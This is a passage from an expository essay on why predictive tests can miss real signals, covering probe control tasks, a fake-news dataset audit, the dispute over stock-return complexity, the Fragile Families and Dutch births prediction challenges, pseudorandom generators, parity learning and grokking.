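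Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the inner workings of networks, low selectivity means only that nobody can tell whether the probe used the property or something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will rescue an answer when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the versions trained on shuffled labels, so they relied on more than position.

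Outside probing, a strong model can find a real signal that the dataset's makers did not intend. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other publishers, so a model could succeed by recognising house style. The subject label alone was enough to classify every held-out article correctly. After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, simple linear models still scored close to perfect.

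Verma then trained models on some topics and tested them on others. The models included a linear model based on word counts and DistilBERT, a transformer with about 66 million parameters. Verma scored them by average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every fake article above every real one. On familiar topics both scored 1.00 to two decimal places. On new topics the linear model fell by 5.2 points, to 0.95, and the transformer fell by 12.9 points, to 0.87. Verma argues that the transformer had fitted the publishers' style more closely and so lost more when style stopped being a good guide. The usual checks did not reveal this weakness, because the transformer was almost perfect on validation articles from the familiar topics.

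The evidence that extra capacity failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it caused the larger drop. The transformer did worse than the best linear model in all five training runs. But another linear model, logistic regression, fell 9.7 points to 0.90, below the transformer's best run of 0.92. Verma also tested only one kind of transformer and did not tune its settings. On a separate set of short political statements, all three models were less accurate than always answering "real". Those statements averaged 18 words and the training articles about 400, which may account for some of the failure.

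### The dispute over stock returns

In a current argument about whether anyone can predict the stock market, a weak model might miss a signal and a strong one might only seem to find it. Standard models predict the market badly, and Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that this is due to the models. They prove, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

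Their main demonstration turns 15 ordinary predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields, into as many as 12,000 random features. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. They fit a linear model to these features using only the last 12 months of returns. An investor following the forecasts would have held more stock when the predicted return was high. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average gain relative to its variability, rose as the number of features grew. A discussion-paper version attributes much of the gain to the strategy's remarkable ability to predict recessions.

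*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) offers a different explanation. When a model has far more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the past 12 monthly returns, with the most weight on months whose predictors most resemble today's. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so those are nearly always the most recent months. The forecast is therefore high after recent gains and low after recent losses, which amounts to an old trading rule known as momentum. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy sells before recessions even though the model has learned nothing about them. On this account, the method's arithmetic produces the rule, which happened to make money in the historical data.

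Nagel tested this in two ways. First, he added a strong artificial pattern of reversals to the returns, so that gains tended to precede losses. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. Second, he scrambled the predictors to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their slow movement and changing volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before. These tests can distinguish between the two explanations because each predicts different results, and both results favoured Nagel's explanation.

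Other critics object to the scoring. Nagel reports that Berk considers the published Sharpe ratios unachievable, because they are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features. Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts across draws before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, add a test similar to shuffling the breeder's heights. They replaced the predictors for each forecast with a block from a randomly chosen period and refitted the model, and did this 100 times. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio at the 33rd percentile of the results, so about two-thirds of the random replacements did better. Once the model included an intercept, its forecasts closely tracked the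 average return of the previous 12 months and did no better than that average.

This is strong evidence that the predictors did not produce the strategy's gains. Guo and colleagues also suggest that the standard predictors lack true forecasting power even in highly flexible models, but their results support this claim much less well. Twelve months of noisy returns are very little to learn from, and Nagel argues that even several decades may be too short to learn a complicated relation. Guo and colleagues got similar results with windows of five and ten years, which strengthens their case somewhat, but a model that could not have learned the signal would also have fallen back on the average.

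Kelly and Malamud replied to the earlier critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025). They maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings, and they stress how hard it is for any model to learn from small samples. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) turn this last point into a test by calculating how much a model should lose by fitting noise and using the result to correct its score.

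The method works for models whose forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Noise in the past outcomes passes through those weights into the forecast. If L is the average sum of the squared weights, the noise adds about L times its own variance to the forecast's error. Researchers can calculate L without knowing anything about the signal. A model that pays this cost and still does about as well as the baseline must have found something to make up for it, so in large samples:

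true R² ≥ (observed R² + L) ÷ (1 + L)

The breeder's linear model had an observed R² of 0.00 and an L of about 0.04, so the true R² is at least 0.04. This lower bound captures the part of the signal that a linear model can use. For monthly stock returns, the observed R² was negative, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the true R² is at least 20 percent. The best existing models reach 1 or 2 percent.

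That would be an extraordinary amount of hidden predictability, and the calculation assumes that the noise is equally variable in every month and unrelated to the predictors. This assumption suits stock returns poorly because markets have calm and turbulent periods. If a model gives past returns less weight in turbulent periods, as Nagel says the 12,000-feature model does, fitting noise harms its forecasts less than the formula assumes, and the bound comes out too high. Chen and colleagues have better evidence for another target, the part of the Treasury bill rate that its previous value does not explain. There the bound implied an R² of at least 10 percent, and a nonlinear model then reached 10 percent on new data. Nobody has yet produced a comparable forecast of stock returns.

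Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two camps. He studies when random-feature models beat a forecast that is always zero. These models use a penalty that shrinks their coefficients to stop them from fitting noise. If the penalty is below a certain level, the model cannot beat the zero forecast, however strong the signal is. Above that level it can in many cases, but a weaker signal needs a heavier penalty, and in some cases no penalty is enough. The signal also has to be stronger if the relation between predictors and returns changes over time. A random-feature model with 12,000 features can therefore miss a real signal just because its penalty is too low.

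## Too little data or the wrong measurements: predicting life outcomes

Both sides of the stock-return dispute accept that a small sample leaves a model little to learn from. But more data of the same kind will not always help, because the inputs may lack the information that matters or the target may be mostly noise. Since a well-organised prediction competition produced poor predictions several years ago, sociologists have been trying to tell these problems apart.

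The competition was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Recht used as an example of a failure with too many possible explanations. Its data come from a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, in which families with unmarried parents were overrepresented. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers and tested the children. By age nine they had 12,942 features (recorded answers and measurements) covering 4,242 families.

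In 2017 the organisers asked hundreds of researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were the child's school grades and "grit", or perseverance. The other four were material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had been through job training. Entrants could train their models on the outcomes of 2,121 families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes were still secret.

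The best R² among the 160 submissions was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoff. A linear regression on four variables picked by an expert did almost as well. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The teams were therefore mostly wrong about the same children, which counts against the idea that each team made its own mistake. But this would also have happened if the survey had missed something important about those children, or if 2,121 families were too few for any technique to learn from.

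### 484 outcomes and thousands of models

Six outcomes are not many, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from household income to whether the interviewer found the home dark inside. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, using 17 kinds of model with many different settings. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a lucky result in the first part would not inflate the final score.

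The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes it was zero or less. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a regression on the single feature most closely associated with the outcome. The median gain over this very simple model was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning model | R² with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
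| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The complex models predicted height much better than the single-feature model, whose only feature was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, a regression on those two features matched the complex models' score of 0.62.

The Challenge's six outcomes were evidently not just an odd selection. One poor family of methods is also unlikely to explain the failures, since linear models, decision trees and neural networks were all tried. On the five outcomes that both studies predicted, the scores were similar to those of the Challenge's winners. The successful predictions of height and income also count against badly broken software, which would have failed on those outcomes too.

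But the 15,160 models all shared a weakness, so they amount to far fewer than 15,160 independent tests. Every model used between 1 and 50 features, which the software had selected by how closely each one alone was associated with the outcome. Two features that matter only in combination, like the two bits of an exclusive or, would usually have been left out, and then even a neural network could not have used them.

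The study also leaves other explanations open. Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey as the Challenge, and only half of the families, because they are saving the other 2,121 for a final check. They did not try newer pretrained models such as TabPFN, a network trained on many other prediction tasks before it sees the survey. They say TabPFN might do better, but that this is an open question.

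### Too few cases

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the error that even the Bayes-optimal predictor makes. Learning error is the sum of the three losses that hid the maize breeder's signal.

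A shortage of cases increases the learning error. Cantrell and colleagues trained their models on about 1,700 families at a time. By the rule used for the breeder, an ordinary linear regression with 50 features would lose roughly 50/1,700, or 0.03, of R² by fitting noise. That is as large as the median R² in the study. A weak signal spread over dozens of features could easily have been missed, although some of the 17 kinds of model limit this loss by shrinking their coefficients. Training on the full sample would halve the loss, which could reveal some weak signals but would not by itself raise R² from 0.03 to 0.30.

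Richer models need data from many more families. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allows them to interact only in pairs. A linear model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate, but the Challenge had only 2,121 training cases. Adding families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Adding features could reduce the irreducible error, but the model would also have more to learn, so predictions might get worse unless the sample grew too.

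A much larger dataset can show how much adding cases alone improves a model's predictions. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The training data came from government registers and covered about four million people aged 18 to 45. It included their income, work, housing and family ties, in most cases going back to the mid-1990s. Each model received an F1 score, which combines the share of new parents that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect model scores 1.

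The best model trained on the registers scored 0.59. When Sivak and colleagues cut its training data to the size of a small survey, it still scored 0.50, and most of the improvement came from the first 100,000 people. So a shortage of people was not the main obstacle for that model. It could still have been the main obstacle for predictions about the American families, where there were only 2,121 cases and 12,942 features to search.

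### Questions that the data do not answer

A second version of the Dutch challenge used survey data. It had only 987 training cases with known outcomes, yet the best model reached an F1 score of 0.76. This is not directly comparable with the register model's 0.59, because F1 depends on how common the outcome is, and 22 percent of the survey sample had a child, against 15 percent in the registers. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the survey model scored 0.63, which is not clearly different from 0.59. They then tested both models on the same 395 people, and the survey model had the lower squared error. The survey's advantage was smaller than the unadjusted scores suggest, but the model using about a thousand survey responses still predicted at least as well as the one using four million records.

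Much of the advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only this information scored 0.64, and 62 percent of the entries in the survey version failed to beat it. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the better models without the questions about intentions, their scores fell substantially, so nothing else in the survey could replace those answers, at least with so few cases.

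In the register version, the best entry was an ensemble of decision trees. A transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, just below it. These very different methods scored almost the same, and adding data on more people hardly helped, because they had already got most of what they could from the registers. Births are more predictable than those scores suggest, since people often know whether they plan to have a child and will say so if asked. If the organisers had run only the register version, many observers would have concluded that births could not be predicted much better.

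Lundberg and colleagues looked for missing information of this kind in the American study. They conducted 114 interviews in 40 families, none of which had been in the Challenge's training data. They chose many of the children because their grades were far above or below the best model's predictions. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades, which made it harder to steer the family towards a convenient explanation.

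One girl, whom the researchers call Lola, had a grade average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.04. During a difficult period for her mother, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The survey had not recorded this help. Another girl, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71. At nine she had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In the interview she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes threw her out or called the police. The survey had included the right question, but its answer options were too coarse to distinguish her from children with much milder problems.

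Stories like these show how a survey can miss something important, but not how much of the total error the omission accounts for. Many children with helpful grandparents still get poor grades, and anyone looking back over a whole childhood can easily find a cause for a surprising result. Lundberg and colleagues did not come away from the interviews with a short list of questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. One topic made a large difference for predicting births, but the missing information about grades may consist of many facts that each matter to only a few children. In that case, researchers would need to ask more questions and survey many more families to learn what the answers mean.

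### Targets that are partly noise

In *Limits to prediction*, their notes for a course at Princeton, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) describe unobserved inputs as missing columns in a dataset and a shortage of cases as missing rows. They list a poorly chosen target as a separate problem. For instance, a pupil's result on a short mathematics test depends partly on which questions come up. A longer test would measure ability with less error, so its results would be easier to predict, although Narayanan and Salganik expect the improvement to level off well below perfect accuracy.

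The effect on R² is easy to calculate when the errors in the target are pure noise, unrelated to the true value or the inputs:

best R² for the recorded target = best R² for the true target × share of the recorded variation that is real

If a quarter of the variation in self-reported grades were noise, even a model that predicted the true grades perfectly would have an R² of only 0.75. Noise in the target also makes learning harder, because the model trains on the same unreliable numbers.

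The case of Charles, one of the children in the interviews, shows how the choice of target can matter. He usually did well at an online school, working in the dining room under his parents' supervision. In the term that the survey happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, but the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. Lundberg and colleagues treat the move to the basement as an event that nobody could have measured when Charles was nine. But it would have affected an average over several years much less, so the model may have predicted his usual performance better than its error suggests.

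Cantrell and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. Outcomes that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. Averaging should cancel some of the noise in individual answers. But the two groups cover different topics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

When the target is a yes-or-no outcome, R² can also be tiny even if a model has found a substantial difference in risk. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictions of such outcomes, 21 percent of the Challenge's training families had experienced a layoff. Suppose that half of all families had a 14 percent risk of a layoff and the other half had a 28 percent risk, and that a model predicted each family's risk correctly. Its R² would be the variance of the risks (0.07², or 0.0049) divided by the variance of the outcome (0.21 × 0.79,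 or about 0.166), which is about 0.03.

The best entry for layoff achieved an R² of 0.03. That score is compatible with one group of families being twice as likely as another to lose a job, a difference that an employment service might care about a great deal. If the rest of the outcome were chance, 0.03 would also be the best possible score. This imaginary case does not show that the actual entry had found everything there was to find.

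### How irreducible is irreducible error?

Yan and Rahal object to calling error irreducible when better measurements might remove it. They divide error into four parts: error from the model, from measuring the target, from measuring the inputs, and from true chance. They count only the last as irreducible, so by their standard much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error is reducible. For example, a survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour or given Hennessey a more extreme answer to choose, and those answers would have distinguished people whose features were identical in the original dataset.

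New kinds of input sometimes help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and reports predictions close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessments. The essays contained useful information long before language models could extract it. This example covers only one generation in one country, and it does not show that essays would have made the Challenge's predictions accurate.

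Part of this dispute is about words. Lundberg and colleagues say that their irreducible error is fixed only for a given prediction task and that changing the task can reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers clearer terms, separating uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only richer data would remove, and both from chance. In the Dutch registers, a larger population would have reduced the first kind, but only new information, such as people's intentions, could have reduced the second.

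Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know when all the removable error is gone. This is a good reason not to announce that lives are unpredictable, but it doesn't support their suggestion that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", because we can't know that a lot of error is left to remove if we can't know how much is left. Better measurements also help only if they detect something that exists when the prediction is made. A medical examination of a nine-year-old might reveal an illness that is already developing, but it would not reveal a road accident five years later.

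### What it would take to infer unpredictability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask when low scores in a competition would justify the conclusion that the outcome itself is hard to predict. They set two conditions:

1. The models are diverse enough, and the dataset large enough, for the best of them to come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.
2. The low scores are not due to unmeasured features or to the way the researchers defined the target.

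The first condition is that the best score is close to the limit for the available inputs. The second is needed to extend a conclusion about those inputs to the outcome itself. With the Dutch registers, the second condition would have failed even if the best model had been close to optimal, because the registers did not record what people intended.

Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the Challenge largely meets the requirement for diverse models, since its 160 submissions covered the relevant approaches of the time. They are less satisfied with the amount of data, because there were too few families for so many features. The interviews by Lundberg and colleagues are evidence that the second condition was not met. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

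There is still a good case that much of the failure is due to real unpredictability. The children had six years to change between the last inputs and the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues describe a girl called Bella, whose father died unexpectedly during those years. Her mother became depressed, and Bella, who had been a happy child, began to struggle at school. Narayanan and Salganik add that the effects of early luck can compound. Someone who is evicted may then lose their job, which may lead to worse trouble, so two people who started in nearly the same position can end up far apart. Earlier data may reveal who is at risk of some later events, but there are many deaths, accidents and chance meetings that nobody could have expected the survey at age nine to predict.

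The births study provides firmer evidence that chance limits prediction, because doctors know much about conception. Two couples with the same characteristics can start trying on the same day and conceive years apart, or one couple may lose the pregnancy. Sivak and colleagues simulated these processes and found that even a model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions would fall short of a perfect score. The best real models did considerably worse than this simulated limit, so this kind of chance explains only part of their error.

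Freiesleben and Zezulka cite studies from other places with similar results. Reoffending, death and long-term unemployment could generally be predicted better than chance, but not very accurately. These studies used different people and records, so it is less likely that a mistake peculiar to the American survey explains the poor predictions. The data may still share some gaps, because few surveys or government records contain much about friendships, daily habits or what someone is thinking of doing next.

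Some life outcomes have been predicted more accurately. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties that reached an R² of 0.53 for the logarithm of hourly wages, although it predicted total income and employment poorly. They also cite high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out. Life outcomes may be too varied to share one level of predictability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a narrower conclusion. Many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. That is all a welfare agency needs to know if it is considering software to predict how teenagers will fare, provided its data resemble the data in these studies. A sociologist who wants to know how much of a life is luck would still have to meet both conditions.

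## Too little training compute

Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict births, no matter how much computing they use. In other cases the inputs completely determine the target and the researcher has plenty of data, but the test still fails because finding the connection would take more computation than anyone can do.

Cryptography provides the extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and a researcher trains a model to predict each bit from the ones before it. Someone with unlimited computing power could check all 2^128 seeds against the first 200 or so bits. Almost certainly only one seed would fit, and it would give every later bit without error, so the signal is about as large as it can be. But a machine that checked a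 billion billion seeds per second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all. If the generator is secure, there is no feasible shortcut, and every test that anyone can run will score at chance.

Cryptographers define security by asking whether a program can tell the generator's output from coin tosses. Let G turn a k-bit seed s into n bits, let u be n fair coin tosses, and let D be a program that reads n bits and answers 0 or 1. G is secure if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

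|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| < negl(k)

Polynomial time means the running time is at most some fixed power of k, and negl(k) shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every c. The two kinds of string are then computationally indistinguishable.

In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that this definition is equivalent to a predictive test, the next-bit test. A generator passes if no polynomial-time program can read the first bits and predict the next one noticeably more than half the time. If a program predicted some bit correctly 60 percent of the time, checking its predictions would help to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which it would predict correctly only 50 percent of the time. Conversely, suppose the generator's n bits are replaced with coin tosses one at a time. If the answers of a distinguishing program D differ by ε between the first string and the last, at least one replacement must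 account for a difference of ε/n or more, and a cryptographer can turn D into a predictor of that bit.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. The definition also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so people trust a particular 128-bit generator because the best known attacks on it have failed.

If these generators exist, no predictive test that uses a feasible amount of compute can be adequate for every signal. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* and most other machine learning textbooks teach methods that work for many useful signals, but Leslie Valiant saw in 1984 that there had to be exceptions. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Valiant's paper introducing a standard theory of efficient learning also pointed out that easy learning would break pseudorandom functions, which are closely related to these generators.

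### Information for an observer with limited compute

V-information already allows for readers who cannot decrypt a message. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also separate what such a reader can learn from what will look random to them. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

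length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For P*, they call the first term the epiplexity and the second the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much compute can extract.

A million bits from the generator have a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because the seed determines them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output of a secure generator has a time-bounded entropy close to its full length, here about a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to a small constant, so both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity are about the same as for a million coin tosses.

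They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Each cell is 0 or 1, and the rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the answer under every rule. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict optimally. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they received more compute, and under rule 30 they made no progress.

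Finzi and colleagues call the outputs of rule 30 inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. That is too strong for this experiment, since anyone who knows the rule can compute the answer in 48 × 64, or about 3,000, cell updates. In another of their experiments, a transformer learned to predict the result of eight updates under the same rule. They define epiplexity and time-bounded entropy over every program within the time limit, but they estimate both by training neural networks, so some of what they measure as randomness may be structure that the networks failed to learn. A high estimate of time-bounded entropy is therefore ambiguous in the same way as any other null result.

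### Transformers and weak generators

Much everyday software uses generators that are fast but not secure. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last:

next number = (a × last number + c) mod m

"Mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Odd and even numbers alternate, so the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps. The second-lowest repeats every four steps, the third every eight, and so on.

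Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them with values of a and c not used in training. For m = 2,048, a one-layer transformer learned the task from 100,000 sequences. It found the repeating digits by itself, and its accuracy jumped each time the input became long enough for another digit to repeat. A two-layer model eventually reached 100 percent accuracy for m = 2^32, or about four billion.

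The task was harder when m was also new to the model. Accuracy then dropped sharply if the transformers had fewer than three layers. A researcher who had tested only one- and two-layer models could easily have concluded that the task was impossible. Tao and colleagues note that it is generally unclear whether such thresholds arise because shallow networks cannot express the solution or because training cannot find it.

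Permuted congruential generators hide the pattern better because they compute a hidden number in the same way but scramble its digits and output only some of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer transformers with up to 52 million parameters on about five billion numbers from one variety of these generators. Each training update used 512 sequences.

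| Modulus m | Training | Position of the predicted number | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 50,000 updates | 128 | near 100% | 0.4% |
| 2^18 | 50,000 updates, with some 2^16 sequences mixed in | 512 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 2^20 | 75,000 updates from scratch | 640 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2^20 | 75,000 updates, starting from the 2^18 model | 640 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 2^22 | 100,000 updates, starting from the 2^20 model | 1,279 | 93% | 0.05% |

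In the two rows for 2^20, the models used the same kind of network and had the same number of updates on the harder task. The model trained from scratch got stuck, while the one that had first learned an easier version succeeded. The second model had 50,000 more updates in total, so a longer run from scratch might have succeeded too. Even the failed run was about forty times as accurate as guessing. That accuracy would have been enough to reveal a signal, but the result would have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether the numbers could be predicted accurately.

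The models also needed about ½√m numbers as input before their accuracy exceeded 90 percent. The default generator in NumPy, a popular software library, is of this type and has m = 2^128. If the same rule held, a transformer would need about nine billion billion numbers, so its failure on NumPy's generator would be no surprise. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers this generator's hidden state from 64 outputs, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attackers knew a, m and the scrambling method and designed an algorithm to exploit them.

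### Parity and the choice of algorithm

The compute needed to find a signal depends heavily on the algorithm. Parity problems are a clear example. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the target is 1 if an odd number of the k bits in a hidden set are 1. XOR is the case where n and k are both 2.

With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible hidden sets, which a laptop can check almost instantly. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13. Even then, 60 examples would almost certainly leave only the right set, because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. The search is the hard part, because a rule that uses nine of the ten correct bits is still right only half the time, so the learner gets no sign that it is close.

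Someone who knows that the target is a parity can avoid the search. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the hidden set and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ = y

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the set in roughly n³ steps, or a million for n = 100. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) puts the number of examples required at n plus a small amount that grows like log n.

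Researchers usually train neural networks by gradient descent instead, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Abbe and Sandon trained a network this way to determine whether the number of black squares in an image was odd or even. They used 1,000 images, each a grid of 169 squares that were black or white at random. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have found the rule from fewer than 200 of the images.

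Training can fail in this way even when the network is large enough to represent the signal. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies a simple kind of network that can compute a parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. It proves that gradient descent with small random disturbances, from a standard random start, makes no meaningful progress unless the number of steps grows exponentially with k. For most settings of the parameters, the gradient is so small that training amounts to a random walk. The proof uses the average error over all possible inputs, so the failure is not caused by a shortage of data. Of the three losses that hid the maize breeder's signal, optimisation error alone is enough to hide the whole signal here.

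Training can also fail without getting trapped at a poor solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of model for parity in which a path to lower error always exists, but from a half-learned state that path can be so flat that further learning is very difficult.

These results apply to particular ways of training. Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent can learn parity if the network's starting parameters are chosen carefully enough. A few wrong labels can ruin the solution found by Gaussian elimination. Computer scientists believe that with even slightly noisy labels, the number of steps any algorithm needs grows like n raised to a multiple of k. If plant height depended on a parity of ten genes, both methods would probably fail to learn it from the breeder's noisy measurements.

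### Successes that came late

Gradient descent can learn small parities, but it may stay at chance for a long time first. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parity problems with up to 30 input bits, where the answer depended on a hidden set of two to four of them. With suitable settings, at least a fifth of the runs solved each problem within 100,000 updates. Most showed no visible improvement for a long time and then improved rapidly. Barak and colleagues also prove that a simplified network has an error rate of at least 49 percent for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

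Repeating a run many times is unlikely to help if every run stops too early. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that succeeded much earlier than usual. A thousand runs that all stop during the plateau therefore provide little more evidence than one.

A network can also fit its training data long before it can predict new data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo a prime number. In their best-known example, a network fitted the training entries almost perfectly within about 1,000 updates, but needed close to a million to do equally well on the held-out entries. They called this delayed success "grokking". If they had stopped after 10,000 updates, the result would have looked like ordinary overfitting.

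Others have since found the same pattern in other tasks. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) studies it in a parity problem where 3 of 40 bits determine the label, using 1,000 training examples. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) explains that a network can first fit such a sample through many accidental patterns in the irrelevant bits. Tao and colleagues' transformers first learned to copy short repeating sequences and only later learned the rule for long ones. But all these tasks have exact rules, so they give the maize breeder, whose data are noisy, much less reason to keep training after the held-out score has stopped improving.

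Large language models have also succeeded at tasks that earlier models failed. In the Word-in-Context task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether a word they share, such as "bank", has the same meaning in both. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.4 percent after reading some worked examples, while guessing would score 50 percent. They suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on such comparisons because it read text in only one direction. In 2022 Wei and colleagues pointed out that Google's PaLM, which also read in one direction, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, though smaller versions of PaLM had not.

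PaLM was also trained on more and different text than GPT-3, so the comparison does not isolate compute. But it does show that a one-directional model could do the task. BERT, a much smaller model, had already scored about 70 percent after training on this specific task, so nobody had reason to doubt that the sentences contained the answer.

Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear only in larger models as "emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If only completely correct answers count, the score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves. In the generator experiments with m = 2,048, for example, each number has eleven binary digits, and Tao and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on whole numbers was about the product of its accuracies on the digits. If accuracy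 on every digit rose steadily from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, accuracy on whole numbers would rise from 0.05 to 0.4, 2, 9 and 31 percent. The first improvement would be very hard to detect with a few hundred test cases.

Finer scoring takes little extra effort and is often worth trying. In Word-in-Context, for example, researchers can record the probability a model gives to the correct answer as well as whether it chose that answer. But finer scoring does not help with every plateau. In the parity experiments, even the loss, which is already a fine-grained score, was nearly flat. Barak and colleagues found signs of progress only when they measured how far the network's parameters had moved from their starting values. This distance grew during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained the network on noise.

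### A carefully controlled failure

Researchers can test some of these explanations before they publish a null result. A study of quantum measurements did so unusually thoroughly.

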